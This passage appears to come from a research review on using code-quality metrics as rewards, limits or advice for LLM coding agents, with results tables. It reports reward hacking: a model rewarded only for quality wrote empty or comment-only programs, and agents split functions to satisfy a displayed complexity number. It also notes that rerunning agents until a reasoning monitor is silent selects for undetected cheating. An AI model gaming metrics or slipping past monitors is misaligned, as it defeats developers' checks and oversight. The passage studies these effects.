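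Recall was still useful to look at, since an agent can't repair a file it never found. It failed as a reward because nothing else in the score penalized irrelevant files.

### A term in the score, a limit or advice

Adding a quality metric to the score carries the risks of any weighted sum. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites an experiment on the extreme case, in which a model was trained with quality as its only reward. The model produced empty programs or only comments, because an empty program has no quality problems.

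Rewarding code quality can work if correctness limits the reward. Robeyns (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, added a quality measure to a training reward, and human annotators preferred the resulting code to code from a model trained without that measure. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement that uses quality only to divide a fixed amount of credit among attempts that pass the tests, so clean code can't make up for a failed test.

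A limit avoids such trade-offs, but Jarmak warns that a noisy one can reject useful work. For example, a function that selects one of twelve commands with a chain of twelve `if` statements has a complexity of 13. It may be readable, but a limit of 10 would reject it while accepting the split function with 15 branches.

Metrics shown to the agent only as advice can't block good code, but they may have no effect. In Metrics-in-the-Loop, DeepSeek revisited only 54% of the functions listed in the complexity messages on Commit0, compared with 94% on SlopCodeBench.

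An agent may optimise a metric even when it is shown only as advice. No reward or gate in that experiment depended on complexity, yet the agents brought nearly all listed functions on SlopCodeBench below the limit, mostly by splitting them. Each agent worked through its task only once, and the tendency to optimise the displayed number could be stronger in an improvement loop with hundreds of rounds.

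A developer can also turn a complexity warning from advice into a limit without meaning to, by rerunning the agent until the warning disappears. Jarmak points out that when a monitor reads an agent's reasoning for signs of cheating, rerunning the agent until the monitor raises no warning selects for runs that the monitor fails to catch. Rerunning it to clear a complexity warning would likewise select for code whose complexity the metric misses.

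### The closest thing to a direct comparison

No study in this section compares all three uses of one metric under the same conditions. Kadam comes closest, using findings from static analyzers, which are programs that look for problems in code without running it. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) had already fed such findings back to a model so it could revise its code, and reported significantly better quality in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*. Kadam compared a version of this loop with other uses of the findings, giving each the same number of model calls.

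The table shows the results for Gemma 4 31B. The contest problems are newer than the model's training data. The issue count comes from an analyzer whose findings include those used in the experiment, and the rating comes from a language model.

| Use of the findings | Issues per 1,000 lines | Quality rating (1–5) | New contest problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 27.7% |
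| Feedback for up to three revisions | 10.2 | 3.94 | 28.5% |
| Choosing the best of four attempts | 19.2 | 4.48 | 29.1% |
| Reward in training, then the best of four | 12.9 | 4.51 | 28.1% |

Feedback removed the most issues, but ratings were much higher when the system wrote four programs and used the findings to choose one. The feedback loop's code was rated 0.17 to 0.54 points lower for all four models in the main experiment. Human raters also scored it slightly lower, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. A developer who looked only at the issue count would have chosen feedback as the best method.

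The differences on the new contest problems are too small to be meaningful. On HumanEval+, an older benchmark that the models had probably seen in training, Gemma solved 96.1% of the problems in one attempt and 86.1% with the feedback loop. The loop kept only revisions that passed the visible tests, but this did not prevent the drop.

These conditions don't match the three uses exactly. The feedback loop was more than advice, because it kept a revision only if the number of findings fell. The choice among four attempts used the findings as a score, but only for programs that had passed the visible tests. None of the conditions set a fixed limit on findings.

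A direct comparison would test the same agent under four conditions, with the same metric given as advice, set as a limit, added to the score, or left out. A second agent that never saw the metric could then add features to each finished program. The number of hidden tests it passed and the tokens it used would measure how easy each program was to extend, independently of the metric.
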